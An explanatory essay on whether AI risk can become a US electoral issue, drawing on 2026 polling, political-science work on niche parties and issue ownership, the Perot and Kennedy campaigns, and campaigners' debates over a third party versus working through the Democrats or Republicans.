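# Can AI risk become an electoral issue, and what would that do to policy?

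## How an issue enters elections

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want the government to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), but very few say that AI decides their vote. In October 2026, Reuters and Ipsos found that most US voters wanted new regulations and thought that neither President Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A week earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of respondents prefer candidates who favor stricter AI guardrails. After the November 3 midterms, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported that, according to the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, AI ranked last among the things that had driven people's votes, at 1%. Yet when pollsters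 asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

That gap is a problem for people who want governments to reduce AI risk, meaning the chance that advanced AI causes large-scale harm through loss of control, catastrophic misuse or accident. Voters who want AI regulated may also be thinking of a data center planned nearby, their jobs, or what chatbots tell their children. Those worries call for different laws, and a politician can act on one while ignoring the rest.

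### Three tests of an electoral issue

An issue is electoral if parties or candidates differ on it, voters weigh it when choosing between them, and it changes enough votes that the parties or candidates adjust their behavior.

A toy calculation shows how weighing and differing work together. Suppose a voter compares candidates A and B on every issue, multiplies A's advantage on each one by how much she cares about it, and adds up the results:

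A's lead over B = sum over all issues of (weight of the issue × A's advantage on it)

Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 10 and AI a weight of 1. She thinks candidate B is 2 points better on the economy and candidate A is 5 points better on AI. B gets her vote, 20 to 5. If her weight on AI rose to 5, A would get it, 25 to 20. If she saw no difference between the candidates on AI, her weight on it wouldn't matter. Real voters don't do sums like this, and many just vote for their usual party. But the example shows how a large majority can favor regulation without affecting an election, if those voters give AI little weight or see no difference between the candidates on it.

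Political scientists call the weight salience: how much voters or parties care about an issue compared with others, as distinct from which side they take. The economy is the standard example of a salient issue, and it ranked first among midterm voters in Hartig (2026), *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, from the Pew Research Center. Living costs also ran well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey that EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) covered on the eve of the vote. A person can hold a firm opinion about AI law and still vote on the price of groceries. (Buchanan's 1% is probably a low estimate of AI's pull, since a question about what drove a vote tends to catch main reasons and miss lesser ones.)

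Local ballot measures work differently because voters can decide on a single issue without weighing it against inflation or the party they normally support. Opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 such contests in November, as Mills noted. The results are good evidence of what people want built near them, but not of what would make them switch parties.

Voters see two kinds of difference between candidates. On a position issue, voters want different outcomes, such as more or less immigration, and parties pick a side. On a valence issue, nearly everyone wants the same outcome, such as less corruption, and parties compete on competence. The same subject can involve both kinds of difference. Magyar, Wagner and Zur argue in *Party strategies* that the two models of competition complement each other, although scholars have often treated them as rivals.

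Issue ownership means that voters see one party as the most competent on an issue, or associate the issue with that party. Americans have long associated health care with the Democrats, for instance. Voters can associate a party with an issue without thinking it competent. A voter may think of the Greens when someone mentions rivers and still doubt that they could run a ministry. In *Issue Salience, Issue Ownership and Issue-Based Vote Choice*, Bélanger and Meguid (2005) use evidence from Canada to argue that a party's reputation on an issue should sway only those voters who think the issue matters.

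Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In a September 2026 New York Times and Siena poll, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, an analyst at the Quinnipiac University Poll said independents were siding with the Democrats on AI.

Whether candidates change their behavior is the hardest of the three things to establish, because politicians react to votes they fear losing as well as to votes they have lost. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said on the panel Mills covered that Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, had both grown more skeptical of data centers as Election Day approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance but said he hadn't seen either governor's internal polling. The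 evidence is usually this limited. A politician may move because of polls, donors, a rival's attack or a sincere change of mind, and the speech looks much the same in each case. The governors' shift on data centers also tells us little about what either would do on loss of control.

### How big parties respond to a small one

When existing parties neglect an issue, its supporters sometimes start their own party. Political scientists call it a niche party if it competes mainly on that issue rather than on the usual economic ones. Green parties are the best-known example. Mainstream parties, such as Labour and the Conservatives in Britain, compete across all issues and regularly lead governments or expect to.

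Scholars disagree about how to define a niche party. The political scientist Bonnie Meguid, who brought the concept into wide use, set three criteria: niche parties reject class-based politics, they raise new issues that often cut across the division between left and right, and voters and rivals see them largely as single-issue parties. In *The niche party concept and its measurement*, Meyer and Miller (2015) use only one criterion, that a niche party emphasizes policy areas its competitors neglect. They measure how far each party's mix of topics departs from the average of its rivals. By this definition, a party can stop being niche without changing its program if its rivals take up its subject. The definition also makes no sense with only two parties, because neither has a group of rivals to be compared with.

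Niche parties have aims besides winning seats. Wagner's *Niche parties and party competition* lists politicization (getting the issue onto the agenda) and contagion (getting other parties to take it up). When contagion works, a mainstream party adopts the challenger's issue or position, which is called co-optation. After the British Greens won 14.9% of the vote in the 1989 European Parliament election, both Labour and the Conservatives tried to look as green as possible. Labour eventually took over the issue and the Greens declined, according to *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), a University of Rochester summary of Meguid's work. Co-optation may advance the cause, weaken the challenger, or both, so whether it counts as a defeat depends on what the challenger wanted.

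Before Meguid, most explanations of niche parties' success looked to a country's wealth, values or institutions. Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, looked instead at what the mainstream parties did, using the votes of green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. In the older spatial theory a party could only move toward a rival's position or away from it. Meguid added that a big party can also change how much the issue matters and who owns it. She distinguished three responses:

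| Response | What the mainstream party does | Salience | Ownership | Expected effect on the niche party's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | Ignores the issue | Falls | No direct change | Falls |
| Accommodate | Adopts the niche party's position | Rises | Shifts toward the mainstream party | Falls |
| Oppose | Argues for the contrary position | Rises | Niche party's hold strengthens | Rises |

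Accommodation should hurt the niche party because voters who care about the issue can now get the same policy from a party with a real chance of governing. By dismissing the issue, big parties signal to voters that it isn't worth their attention. *Populists, greens and the new map of European politics* (Berman 2019) points out that this works only if the issue is minor or fleeting. If it lasts, the big parties have left it to the niche party. Berman also thinks that accommodation works best early, before voters link the issue with the niche party. After that, every speech on the subject draws attention to that party.

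Opposition raises the salience of an issue the other side owns, which looks like a mistake on this account, but it can still be rational when another party loses the votes. A conservative party that loudly attacks environmentalists may lose few of its own voters while driving many center-left voters to the Greens. For this reason, Meguid (2008), *Position, Salience, and Ownership*, examines the responses of both mainstream parties together and treats the fortunes of niche parties as largely by-products of the contest between mainstream ones.

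A cruder version of this tactic needs no policy argument. In the 2000 US presidential election, the Republican Leadership Council paid for television ads praising the environmental record of Ralph Nader, the Green candidate. Most of Nader's voters came from the Democratic side. *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* credits the ads with tipping the election to the Republicans, but doesn't estimate how many votes they changed.

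To test these claims, researchers have to decide which response each party chose. Grant and Tilley (2018) used election manifestos to recheck Meguid's argument on green parties in *Fertile soil*. They counted a party as dismissive if it gave less than 5% of its manifesto to green issues, for or against. Above that level, a party was accommodating if more than 60% of those statements leaned green and opposing if fewer than 40% did. Parties in between also counted as dismissive, because voters could hardly tell where they stood. By that standard, a party that gave AI one paragraph in a long platform would still count as dismissive. Researchers still dispute how well the three responses work, and Grant and Tilley found that the effect of accommodation depends on the niche party's age.

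### Why electoral rules matter

The same share of the vote can give a small party power in one country and none in another. For example, a party might win 6% of the national vote in a country with a 100-seat parliament.

Under proportional representation, parties receive seats roughly in line with their votes, but many countries exclude parties below a threshold of 3%, 4% or 5%. Suppose a party wins 6% of the vote in a country with a 5% threshold and a 100-seat parliament. If the parties below the threshold have 4% between them, the seats are shared among parties with the other 96% of votes, and the small party gets about six. If the left then holds 48 seats and the right 46, neither has a majority alone, but either would have one with the small party, which can ask for a law or a ministry in return for its support. With 4.9% of the vote, it would have had no seats to bargain with.

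Under single-member plurality, each of 100 districts elects the one candidate with the most votes. If the party's 6% is spread evenly, it comes nowhere near first in any district and wins no seats. If all its voters lived in 12 districts of equal size, it would average 50% there and could win most of them. Regional parties survive under plurality rules through this kind of concentration, but concern about AI risk has no obvious regional base. The British Greens won 14.9% of the vote in the 1989 European Parliament election but no seats, because Britain then used plurality for those elections.

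A small party can change who wins a seat even if it wins none itself. In a district where the leading candidate has 48% of the vote, the runner-up 46% and the small party 6%, the small party has decided the result if more than four of its six points would otherwise have gone to the runner-up. The winner is then the candidate most of its voters like less. Democrats accused Ralph Nader of causing this in 2000. The threat of doing it can give a small party some leverage over the big party closest to its views, at the risk of making enemies there.

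Grant and Tilley distinguish this mechanical loss of seats from a psychological effect, in which people avoid a small party because they don't want to waste their vote. But across 347 elections in 32 countries, they found that the electoral system made little difference to green parties' share of the vote. Their data exclude the United States, which usually elects members of Congress by single-member plurality. A commenter on *Minor political parties as an advocacy strategy*, who had stood several times for Australia's Animal Justice Party, understood the US and British systems to be harder for small parties, especially the US one. However, American voters choose the major parties' candidates in primary elections, so an outsider can try to win a major party's nomination instead of running against it.

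### What campaigners want and how they hope to get it

People worried about AI risk ask governments for measures that vary widely in strictness. The lighter ones include tests of AI systems before release and a duty to report dangerous incidents. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the panel that Mills covered, mentioned both and said that existing liability law would not be adequate for existential risk. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, wanted a dedicated federal agency to evaluate systems before deployment. Some campaigners go further and want to require a government license to build or release the most capable systems. Others want to limit or ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything.

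Preventing an AI disaster is a valence issue, since nobody campaigns for one. A ban is a position issue, because it would cost companies money and take products away from users, and many people would oppose it. Testing rules fall somewhere in between. A politician can therefore support the goal without political risk while opposing every measure that would serve it.

Allies can also make compromise harder. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a coalition of child safety groups, labor unions and populists, most of whom would never accept a deal that gave the AI industry preemption (a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject) in return for narrow AI safety rules.

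The case for turning to elections starts with the scale of the policies being demanded. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for a strict regulatory framework enforced worldwide. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply to him, asks how anyone expects to achieve this without a political movement. Campaigners who take that question seriously give three different answers.

Some campaigners want a party of their own. *The case for an AI safety political party in the US* argues that one could be a comparatively cheap way to win government action, with a reasonable chance of success. Others would work through the existing major parties. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* urges readers to help elect a president, from either party, who shares their concerns. The third strategy is to keep the cause out of party competition and persuade whoever holds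 office. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* makes a version of this case to the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to do good using evidence and calculation and has funded much work on AI risk. The paper argues that influencing sitting officials does more good than getting the movement's own people elected. Campaigners who take this approach would rather the parties never differed on AI risk, so they would see its becoming an electoral issue in the full sense as a sign that something had gone wrong.

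## The case for a party devoted to AI safety

The fullest argument for a separate party comes from Oliver Kuperman, who published *The case for an AI safety political party in the US* on the web forum LessWrong in September 2025. He thinks only governments can stop competing AI companies from cutting corners, and that the US government has done very little. He also doubts lobbying will change this. He cites a study by Amy McKay, which found that 3.5 lobbyists for a new proposal are needed to counteract one against it, and he also expects AI companies to outspend their critics.

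He also doesn't expect public opinion to be enough by itself. In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, he points out that most Americans have favored legal marijuana since 2013, yet federal law still bans it. He argues that Congress often ignores popular policies when doing so doesn't threaten anyone's reelection.

Kuperman thinks a party could create that threat without winning a seat. It could get AI risk into debates and news coverage, give supporters something to join and work for, make their views more respectable, and force the major parties to compete for its voters. A revised version, *The Case for a Pro-AI-Safety Political Party in the US*, calls for a centrist party with positions on other issues too, because one that talked only about AI would look unserious. He suggests it spend 10% to 25% of its time on AI and promise help for people who lose their jobs to automation.

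No country appears to have a registered party founded on AI risk, although a very small or new one could easily escape notice. The closest may be the Australian Renaissance Party, a group that calls itself a new, "AI-centric" party. Its *About the ARP* mentions no registration or election results, and the group's main concern is how automation will affect work and human purpose.

Other parties have used AI without campaigning against its dangers. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, won a seat in Japan's upper house in 2025 and now leads Team Mirai, which uses technology to involve citizens in politics, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026). The Conversation's *Britain’s first AI politician claims he will bring trust back to politics* describes how Smarter UK ran an AI avatar of a businessman for Parliament. Denmark's Synthetic Party, whose leader is an AI,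 had 11 of the 20,000 signatures it needed to stand when VICE published *This Danish Political Party Is Led by an AI*.

Some campaigners have stopped short of forming a party. ASVA, a British group, asks voters to sign an AI safety pledge and plans to publish how many have signed and in which constituencies, according to its *Founding Statement*. That would let politicians see how many votes were at stake without anyone running against them.

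### What votes cost

Kuperman compiled the spending of presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2024 and divided each total by the candidate's percentage of the vote. Some of his figures, which include outside groups where he had data:

| Candidate | Spending | Share of vote | Spending per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase Oliver, Libertarian, 2024 | $0.46 million | 0.42% | $1.1 million |
| Jill Stein, Green, 2024 | $2.2 million | 0.56% | $4.0 million |
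| Gary Johnson, Libertarian, 2016 | $13.3 million | 3.28% | $4.0 million |
| Cornel West, independent, 2024 | $1.3 million | 0.05% | $24.0 million |
| Kamala Harris, Democrat, 2024 | $1,995 million | 48.3% | $41.3 million |

All the campaigns together spent an average of about $18 million per percentage point of the vote, after a rough adjustment for inflation. At that rate, winning 5% in 2028 would cost $90 million, which Kuperman treats as close to the worst case. It would cost about $20 million at Stein's rate, and at Oliver's rate $12 million would be enough to win 10%.

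These projections assume that each additional percentage point of the vote costs the same, and the data give little support for that. No minor candidate in Kuperman's table got more than 3.3%, so 5% and 10% are outside the range of his data. Oliver's votes were cheap partly because the Libertarian Party already had a name and an organization. He spent about a sixth as much as Jo Jorgensen, the party's candidate in 2020, and got more than a third of her vote share, so many of his votes probably had little to do with spending.

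A new party would start without these advantages. West, who ran without an established party, missed the ballot in most states, and at what he spent per vote, winning 5% would cost $120 million. The data show that a few million dollars can pay for a national campaign that wins less than 1% of the vote, but they can't show what it would cost to reach 5%. They also leave out Ross Perot, who ran too early to be included, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the two candidates whose influence Kuperman most admires.

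### Ross Perot and the Reform Party

Perot, a Texas billionaire, ran for president as an independent in 1992 against George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. He campaigned against budget deficits, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the power of lobbyists. He led the polls throughout June, dropped out and came back in the fall. He won 18.9% of the vote, the highest share for a third candidate since 1912, but carried no states.

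The political scientists Ronald Rapoport and Walter Stone studied Perot's supporters for more than a decade. Perot's headquarters gave them a file of over 500,000 people who had called his toll-free number, according to *The Third-Party Dynamic*, Dave Denison's review of their book in the Texas Observer. Rapoport and Stone surveyed a random sample of the callers in 1992 and surveyed the same people again after the elections of 1994, 1996 and 2000.

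Rapoport and Stone, in *Three's a Crowd* (2005), argue that most American third parties follow a pattern. The party's first election reveals a group of voters whom the major parties have ignored. One or both major parties then court them, and the third party does badly in the next election, but the major party that absorbs these voters also changes.

In William & Mary's *Q&A with Rapoport* (2005), Rapoport says that a third party has an opening when the major parties hold similar positions and much of the public is far from both. For example, both parties supported NAFTA and neither wanted to deal with the deficit, while Perot was willing to call for a higher gasoline tax. Rapoport disagrees with the many people who remember Perot as a centrist.

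After 1992 the Republicans courted Perot's voters more successfully than the Democrats. Their Contract with America, a list of promises for the 1994 congressional elections, left out social issues and emphasized political reform. In a Los Angeles Times op-ed, *Donald Trump* (2015), Rapoport and Stone attribute this partly to Perot's success. The American Presidency Project's *Contract with America* (1994) includes a "first-ever vote on term limits" and a pledge to make the deficit smaller than it would otherwise have been. Perot recommended voting Republican, though a poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Perot Voters Leaning to the Right in ’94* (1994) found that only 30% of his supporters knew this.

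Perot's voters split evenly between the parties in the 1992 House elections. In 1994 they voted two to one for the Republicans, who won the House for the first time in 40 years. Among the volunteers in the survey, the share who campaigned for a Republican House candidate rose from 10% to 31%, while the share who campaigned for a Democratic one rose from 12% to 21%.

Perot's campaign may not have caused this. The Democratic pollster Peter Hart thought that these voters had left Bush for Perot and were now returning to the Republicans. *The Presidential Pulse and the 1994 Midterm Congressional Election* attributes the Democrats' losses partly to a longer-term realignment toward the Republicans. But the volunteers who had worked for Perot before he dropped out had preferred Clinton to Bush by almost two to one, so most of them weren't returning Republicans. Rapoport also found that the more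 people had done for Perot in 1992, the more they did for Republicans in later elections, even allowing for how active they had been before he ran. That is fairly good evidence that his campaign produced activists whom a major party could recruit.

The evidence that it changed policy is weaker. Congress approved NAFTA in 1993 despite Perot's opposition. Soon after the 1994 election, the Los Angeles Times' *Fissures Emerge Within GOP Over ‘Contract’* reported that term limits looked too contentious for quick action. The House held the promised vote in 1995, but the constitutional amendment fell short of the two-thirds it needed. The Ripon Society (1996), a group of moderate Republicans, complained that the most popular parts of the Contract never became law and that the party's leaders were indifferent or hostile to term limits. The federal budget reached a surplus in 1998, but a strong economy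 and Clinton's policies helped, and it's hard to say how much Perot contributed.

Rapoport and Stone claim only that the Republican Party ended up closer to Perot's positions than it would have been without his supporters. Denison was harsher, writing that "the Reform Party was swallowed up and so were the reforms."

Perot founded the Reform Party in 1995 and won 8.4% of the vote as its presidential candidate in 1996. Rapoport and Stone surveyed activists that year and found the new party so close to the Republicans that it had little ideological space of its own, as Meguid's account of accommodation would predict.

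An AI safety party might find a similar opening, since most voters fault both Trump and Congress on AI risks. Attracting a fifth of the electorate would be much harder, given how few people now base their vote on AI. If the party succeeded, a major party might win those voters over with something like the term-limits vote, such as a promise of hearings or a bill that its leaders didn't expect to pass.

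### Kennedy's bargain

Kennedy had a much smaller following but gained more direct influence over policy. He was averaging about 5% in the polls in 2024 when, in Kuperman's account, he agreed to drop out and endorse Donald Trump in exchange for control of the Department of Health and Human Services. The department then canceled hundreds of millions of dollars of funding for mRNA vaccines, and the US stopped funding Gavi, an international vaccination organization. Kuperman calls the effects arguably very negative but thinks they show how much a third candidate can obtain. He sees little reason to believe the department would have gone so far without Kennedy.

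He also notes that many of Kennedy's supporters probably backed him for reasons other than vaccines. If that's right, a candidate could build a following on a broader platform and use it to advance AI safety.

One case can't show how often this works, though, and Kuperman accepts that future nominees may be less willing to make a deal. Kennedy also had a famous name and wanted to run a department that already had the powers he meant to use. An AI safety candidate could ask for a cabinet post too, but a licensing system or a ban on superintelligence would probably need an act of Congress.

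### The spoiler calculation

Suppose an AI safety party wins 2 points in a closely divided state. Of these, 1.2 come from the major party nearer to it on AI, 0.4 from the farther one, and 0.4 from people who would otherwise have stayed home. The change in the margin between the major parties is:

1.2 lost by the nearer party − 0.4 lost by the farther party = 0.8 points against the nearer party

The people who would have stayed home don't affect the margin. If the nearer party would have won by 50.3 to 49.7, it now loses by 49.1 to 49.3, counting both as percentages of the original turnout. A shift of 0.8 points can decide a presidential election. In 2016 Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by less than that in each state.

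The nearer party therefore has a reason to offer a stronger AI policy. If the policy won back the party's 1.2 points and lost it less than that elsewhere, the party would gain votes overall. If the policy won over all of the small party's voters, the nearer party's margin would improve by 2 points.

But if the nearer party refuses and the small party runs anyway, the same 0.8 points help elect the side that cares less about AI risk. Kuperman expects Republicans to be the more resistant party because they have traditionally opposed regulation. He concedes that if a somewhat friendly Democrat faced a hostile Republican in 2028, an AI safety party might do best to endorse the Democrat in swing states or drop out altogether. He believes it could still extract concessions first, but that seems hard if the Democrat knows in advance that the party will back down. To win concessions, the party's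 leaders have to seem willing to let the worse candidate win, and supporters who fear a catastrophe may not go along with that.

Perot's campaign avoided this problem because his support was balanced between the two parties. Split Ticket's *Examining Ross Perot’s Impact on the 1992 Presidential Election Results* (2023) used an exit poll that asked his voters whom they would have chosen without him, and concluded that Bush would have lost anyway. In their 2015 op-ed, Rapoport and Stone expected support for an independent run by Trump to be far less balanced, because his main issue, immigration, divided Republicans. They cited a poll in which Trump's entry widened Hillary Clinton's lead over Jeb Bush from 6 points to 16.

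An AI safety party would have to choose between these models. If it drew equally from both sides, it would avoid spoiling elections, but neither party would have to fear it. If it drew mostly from Democrats, it could put pressure on them, but any success would tend to make AI safety a Democratic cause.

### Polarization, ballots and people

Seth Herd, a commenter on Kuperman's first essay, feared that once one party took up AI safety, the other would try to tear it down, as happened with the environment. Kuperman replied that a third party with moderate positions would reduce the danger. He added that he would rather have one party support AI safety and the other oppose it than have both ignore it.

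Whether he's right depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose that while both parties neglect the issue, a strong law has a 5% chance of passing in the next presidential term. Suppose also that if the parties divided, the chance would be 30% under the supportive party and zero under the other, with each equally likely to govern. The overall chance would then be 15%, which favors Kuperman. But if quiet work with both parties could have raised it to 20%, division would be the worse outcome. The supportive party's law would also have to survive the next change of government. (The numbers are invented.)

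Getting on the ballot is a more practical obstacle. Perot's supporters submitted 5.3 million signatures to qualify in all 50 states. Kuperman would use signature gathering as an early test, so that organizers could give up before spending much if it failed. Petition drives can also bring in volunteers, as they did for Perot.

Finding good candidates and staff may be harder. Kuperman is reassured by campaigns that won votes cheaply without charismatic candidates or a compelling message. But Rapoport thought that a third party needs voters who care about its issue and a person who can mobilize them. The campaigns in Kuperman's table that lacked such a person mostly finished below 1%.

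Another objection is that if enough voters cared about AI to sustain a party, politicians in the existing parties would have a strong incentive to take up the issue themselves. Kuperman would welcome that, but he doubts they would do it without pressure. He also thinks a party primary is harder for an outsider than a third-party run, because primaries favor candidates who please the party's base.

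By 2026 he had put his hopes in a single candidate. *Draft Moskovitz* urges Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has long been committed to AI safety, to run for president, and argues that even a losing campaign would draw attention to the issue and build a political network. A commenter on *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* argued that a 10% chance of persuading whoever wins to accept a treaty against superintelligence is better than a 1% chance of electing a committed president. Kuperman answered that campaigners could try both, and that politicians wouldn't be persuaded until they saw that voters cared.

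## The case for winning over a major party

Seth Herd, who warned Kuperman that one party's support for AI safety could turn the other against it, wants campaigners to work inside both parties. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd predicts that because the public dislikes AI, general-election candidates will talk about AI caution by default, whether or not they mean it. The primaries would then decide whether the nominees are sincere. No sitting president will be running in 2028, so both parties' nominations are open.

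Herd would take the arguments to politicians who could plausibly win and show them how those arguments might help them do it, rather than look for an unknown with the right beliefs. One commenter noted that prediction markets gave at least an 80% chance that the next president would be one of 10 to 20 leading contenders, who have two years to learn about AI and change their positions.

A president could also do a good deal without Congress. Kuperman's examples are using emergency economic powers to restrict exports of AI chips and using the Defense Production Act to force companies to disclose more about their models. A successor could undo such orders just as quickly, so they are better suited to an emergency than to a permanent licensing system.

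Another commenter objected that AI wouldn't decide many primary votes. In the poll he cited, a third of voters named the economy as their top issue and 7% named immigration, while AI didn't appear at all. Herd agreed that this was true of voters today, but thought AI could fairly easily reach immigration's 7% because voters' concerns are so scattered. He thought that would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. Advisers who worry about AI might then change what the candidate believes. This is only a forecast, and voters in Buchanan's post-election poll ranked AI last.

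Campaigners also have to learn how to run on the issue. Richardson (2025), in *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, pointed out that they didn't know who their base was, which messages worked or how opponents would attack them. He thought they could find out only by running a real campaign and suggested starting with the 2026 midterms. Some did, backing candidates such as Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in Manhattan. What they learned there may not help much in South Carolina.

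Kuperman, who first argued for a third party, now wants to draft Dustin Moskovitz to seek the Democratic nomination. He claims only that Moskovitz's chance of winning it is above zero. Even if Moskovitz lost, Kuperman argues, he could gather enough support in a crowded field to bargain with the eventual nominee, perhaps for a post overseeing AI policy. Democratic rules make this difficult, since a candidate generally needs 15% of the vote in a state or district to win delegates there.

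Moskovitz gave $39 million to political causes in the 2024 cycle and could pay for the start of a campaign himself. Kuperman admits that his wealth could hurt him with Democratic primary voters. The party's complaint about AI is largely about technology billionaires, so he would be an awkward messenger for it. Critics on LessWrong added that he has no record as a campaigner, that voters would link him to Facebook, and that he was an early funder of the AI company Anthropic.

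### Parties as coalitions of groups

A well-known theory of American parties explains why a small group might try to influence nominations. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) argues that interest groups and activists, or "policy demanders", form the core of a party. They agree on a shared program and then nominate politicians who will carry it out. The more usual view is that ambitious politicians run the party and adopt whatever program will win elections.

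The groups cooperate for the same reason that legislators trade votes. Suppose each of three groups wants a policy that benefits it by 3 and harms each of the others by 1. If none cooperate, every policy fails and each group gets 0. If all three policies pass, each group gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. But if two groups support each other and shut out the third, they get 3 − 1 = 2 each, and the third loses 2. An AI safety group would want to be one of the two, and it would have to work for its partner's demands in return.

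A group could lobby officeholders, but Bawn and colleagues think lobbying works reliably only on politicians who already agree. The group can see how a senator votes, but it can't easily see whether she is doing the private work of building support for a bill, which matters more. The group has more leverage before a nomination, because several hopefuls are competing for its money and volunteers, and it can pick one who has already shown commitment. Few people vote in primaries, and those who do can't just choose by party, so a little help can make a large difference.

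The theory also depends on the "electoral blind spot", the range of positions that voters can't tell apart. After adjusting for lucky guesses, the paper estimates that about 38% of voters in 2000 didn't know that George W. Bush was more conservative than Al Gore. Parties can therefore nominate people somewhat more extreme than most voters would like. If that's right, AI risk could shape policy without moving many votes in a general election. But AI companies can use the blind spot too, and their super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) can advertise to the same inattentive primary voters.

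The best evidence for the theory comes from abortion. Martin Cohen, one of the coauthors, studied about 100 districts and found that Republicans owed an important part of their gains in Congress in the 1990s to replacing candidates who were noncommittal on abortion with ones who opposed it. Activists brought this about by beating business-minded Republicans in primaries.

Allies within a party can push it toward a cause, as unions did with the Democrats on civil rights. Unions had joined the party for other reasons. In the 1940s, the Democrats in Congress who supported civil rights most strongly came from districts with many union members, rather than from those with many Black residents.

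Bawn and colleagues say that critical tests of their theory are hard to find and that they are only showing it to be plausible. Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* describes a rival account in which politicians stay in charge but have to attend to the groups around them. If groups choose the nominees, a few thousand committed activists and donors might be enough to win over a party, but if politicians are in charge, they will want to know how many votes AI safety can bring them.

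### Why some alliances last

In *When Movements Anchor Parties*, Schlozman calls a movement an anchoring group if it gives up acting independently, allies with a major party, and gains broad influence there through the money, votes and networks it brings. He thinks a party accepts such an ally only if both its pragmatic members and those who sympathize with the movement expect the party to keep winning majorities with the movement inside it.

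Organized labor won over the Democrats. Unions spent millions of dollars to reelect Franklin Roosevelt in 1936, and in 1944 the union leader Sidney Hillman probably blocked one candidate for the party's vice-presidential nomination.

The Christian Right did the same with the Republicans. In 1970s surveys, Republicans were less supportive of restricting abortion than Democrats were. But evangelical leaders could reach millions of churchgoers whose party loyalties weren't yet fixed, and in August 1980 Ronald Reagan told 15,000 conservative evangelicals in Dallas, "I want you to know that I endorse you," a line a televangelist had given him. Schlozman credits much of the work behind both alliances to brokers, mid-ranking people with close ties to both the party and the movement.

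The movement against the Vietnam War failed this test even though many of its members rose to the top of the Democratic Party. Schlozman tells Engler and Engler in *How to Take Over a Political Party* that these members brought no organized movement with them, so nobody kept pressing the party for a less warlike foreign policy. The AI safety movement could easily fail in the same way. It has wealthy donors and experts who could staff an administration, but it has few organized voters and no institutions like union halls or churches. If its members took government jobs and the issue then faded from the news, they might have no organized support.

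Winning over a party may also take too long. Unions were already trading support for promises from Democratic presidential candidates in 1908, and the conservative networks behind the 1980 campaign dated back to Barry Goldwater's run in 1964. Herd and Kuperman think the decisive years for AI may come in the next presidential term.

Movements that ally with a party also have to give things up. Unions expelled their Communist-led affiliates in the late 1940s and lost some of their most dedicated organizers. The Christian Right accepted a lower priority than economic conservatives. The sociologist Frances Fox Piven thinks that movements win by causing disruption from outside. Commons Library's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* contrasts her view with Schlozman's. Schlozman replies that no movement has kept up militancy across American society for decades.

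He recommends an alliance with one party only for groups that want to change the balance of power. Groups that want a "sliver of policy" should, he says, work with both parties, as drug companies do. A duty to report AI incidents looks like the second kind of goal, while a ban on superintelligence looks more like the first, because it would stop some of the country's richest companies from doing what they most want to do.

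### The Democratic route

Democrats' existing distrust of large companies can lead them to take up AI risk. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, is the best-known politician to link that distrust to human extinction, and he has proposed banning superintelligence. Democrats were slow to follow him. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that some of the party's strategists feared it would be unprepared. By the end of October, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Democrats were using anxiety about AI to rally supporters. Ten days after the midterms, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026) described an effort to work out what the party should offer worried voters.

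Allied groups could supply the organized voters that AI safety lacks. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, and Common Sense Media, a child safety group, both opposed the 2025 attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In Pittsburgh, a small AI safety coalition has signed up the University of Pittsburgh's student Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each.

The weakness of this route is that allies may have different goals. A commenter on Herd's post described Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as the sponsor of a bill to halt data center construction until Congress passes a list of laws, including government review of AI models before release. The commenter also said that Ocasio-Cortez regards AI as a bubble. Herd thinks a president who regulated AI harshly to protect jobs would probably also slow the development of dangerous systems. But a politician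 who doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to hold out for model review once unions have their job protections.

### The Republican route

Several kinds of Republicans worry about AI. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump in 2025 urging him to develop AI quickly but not to build smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser, has backed a ban on superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who often attacks large technology companies, and a Democratic colleague introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems. Herd also expects fear of losing control of AI to spread among national security officials, whose job is to look for threats early.

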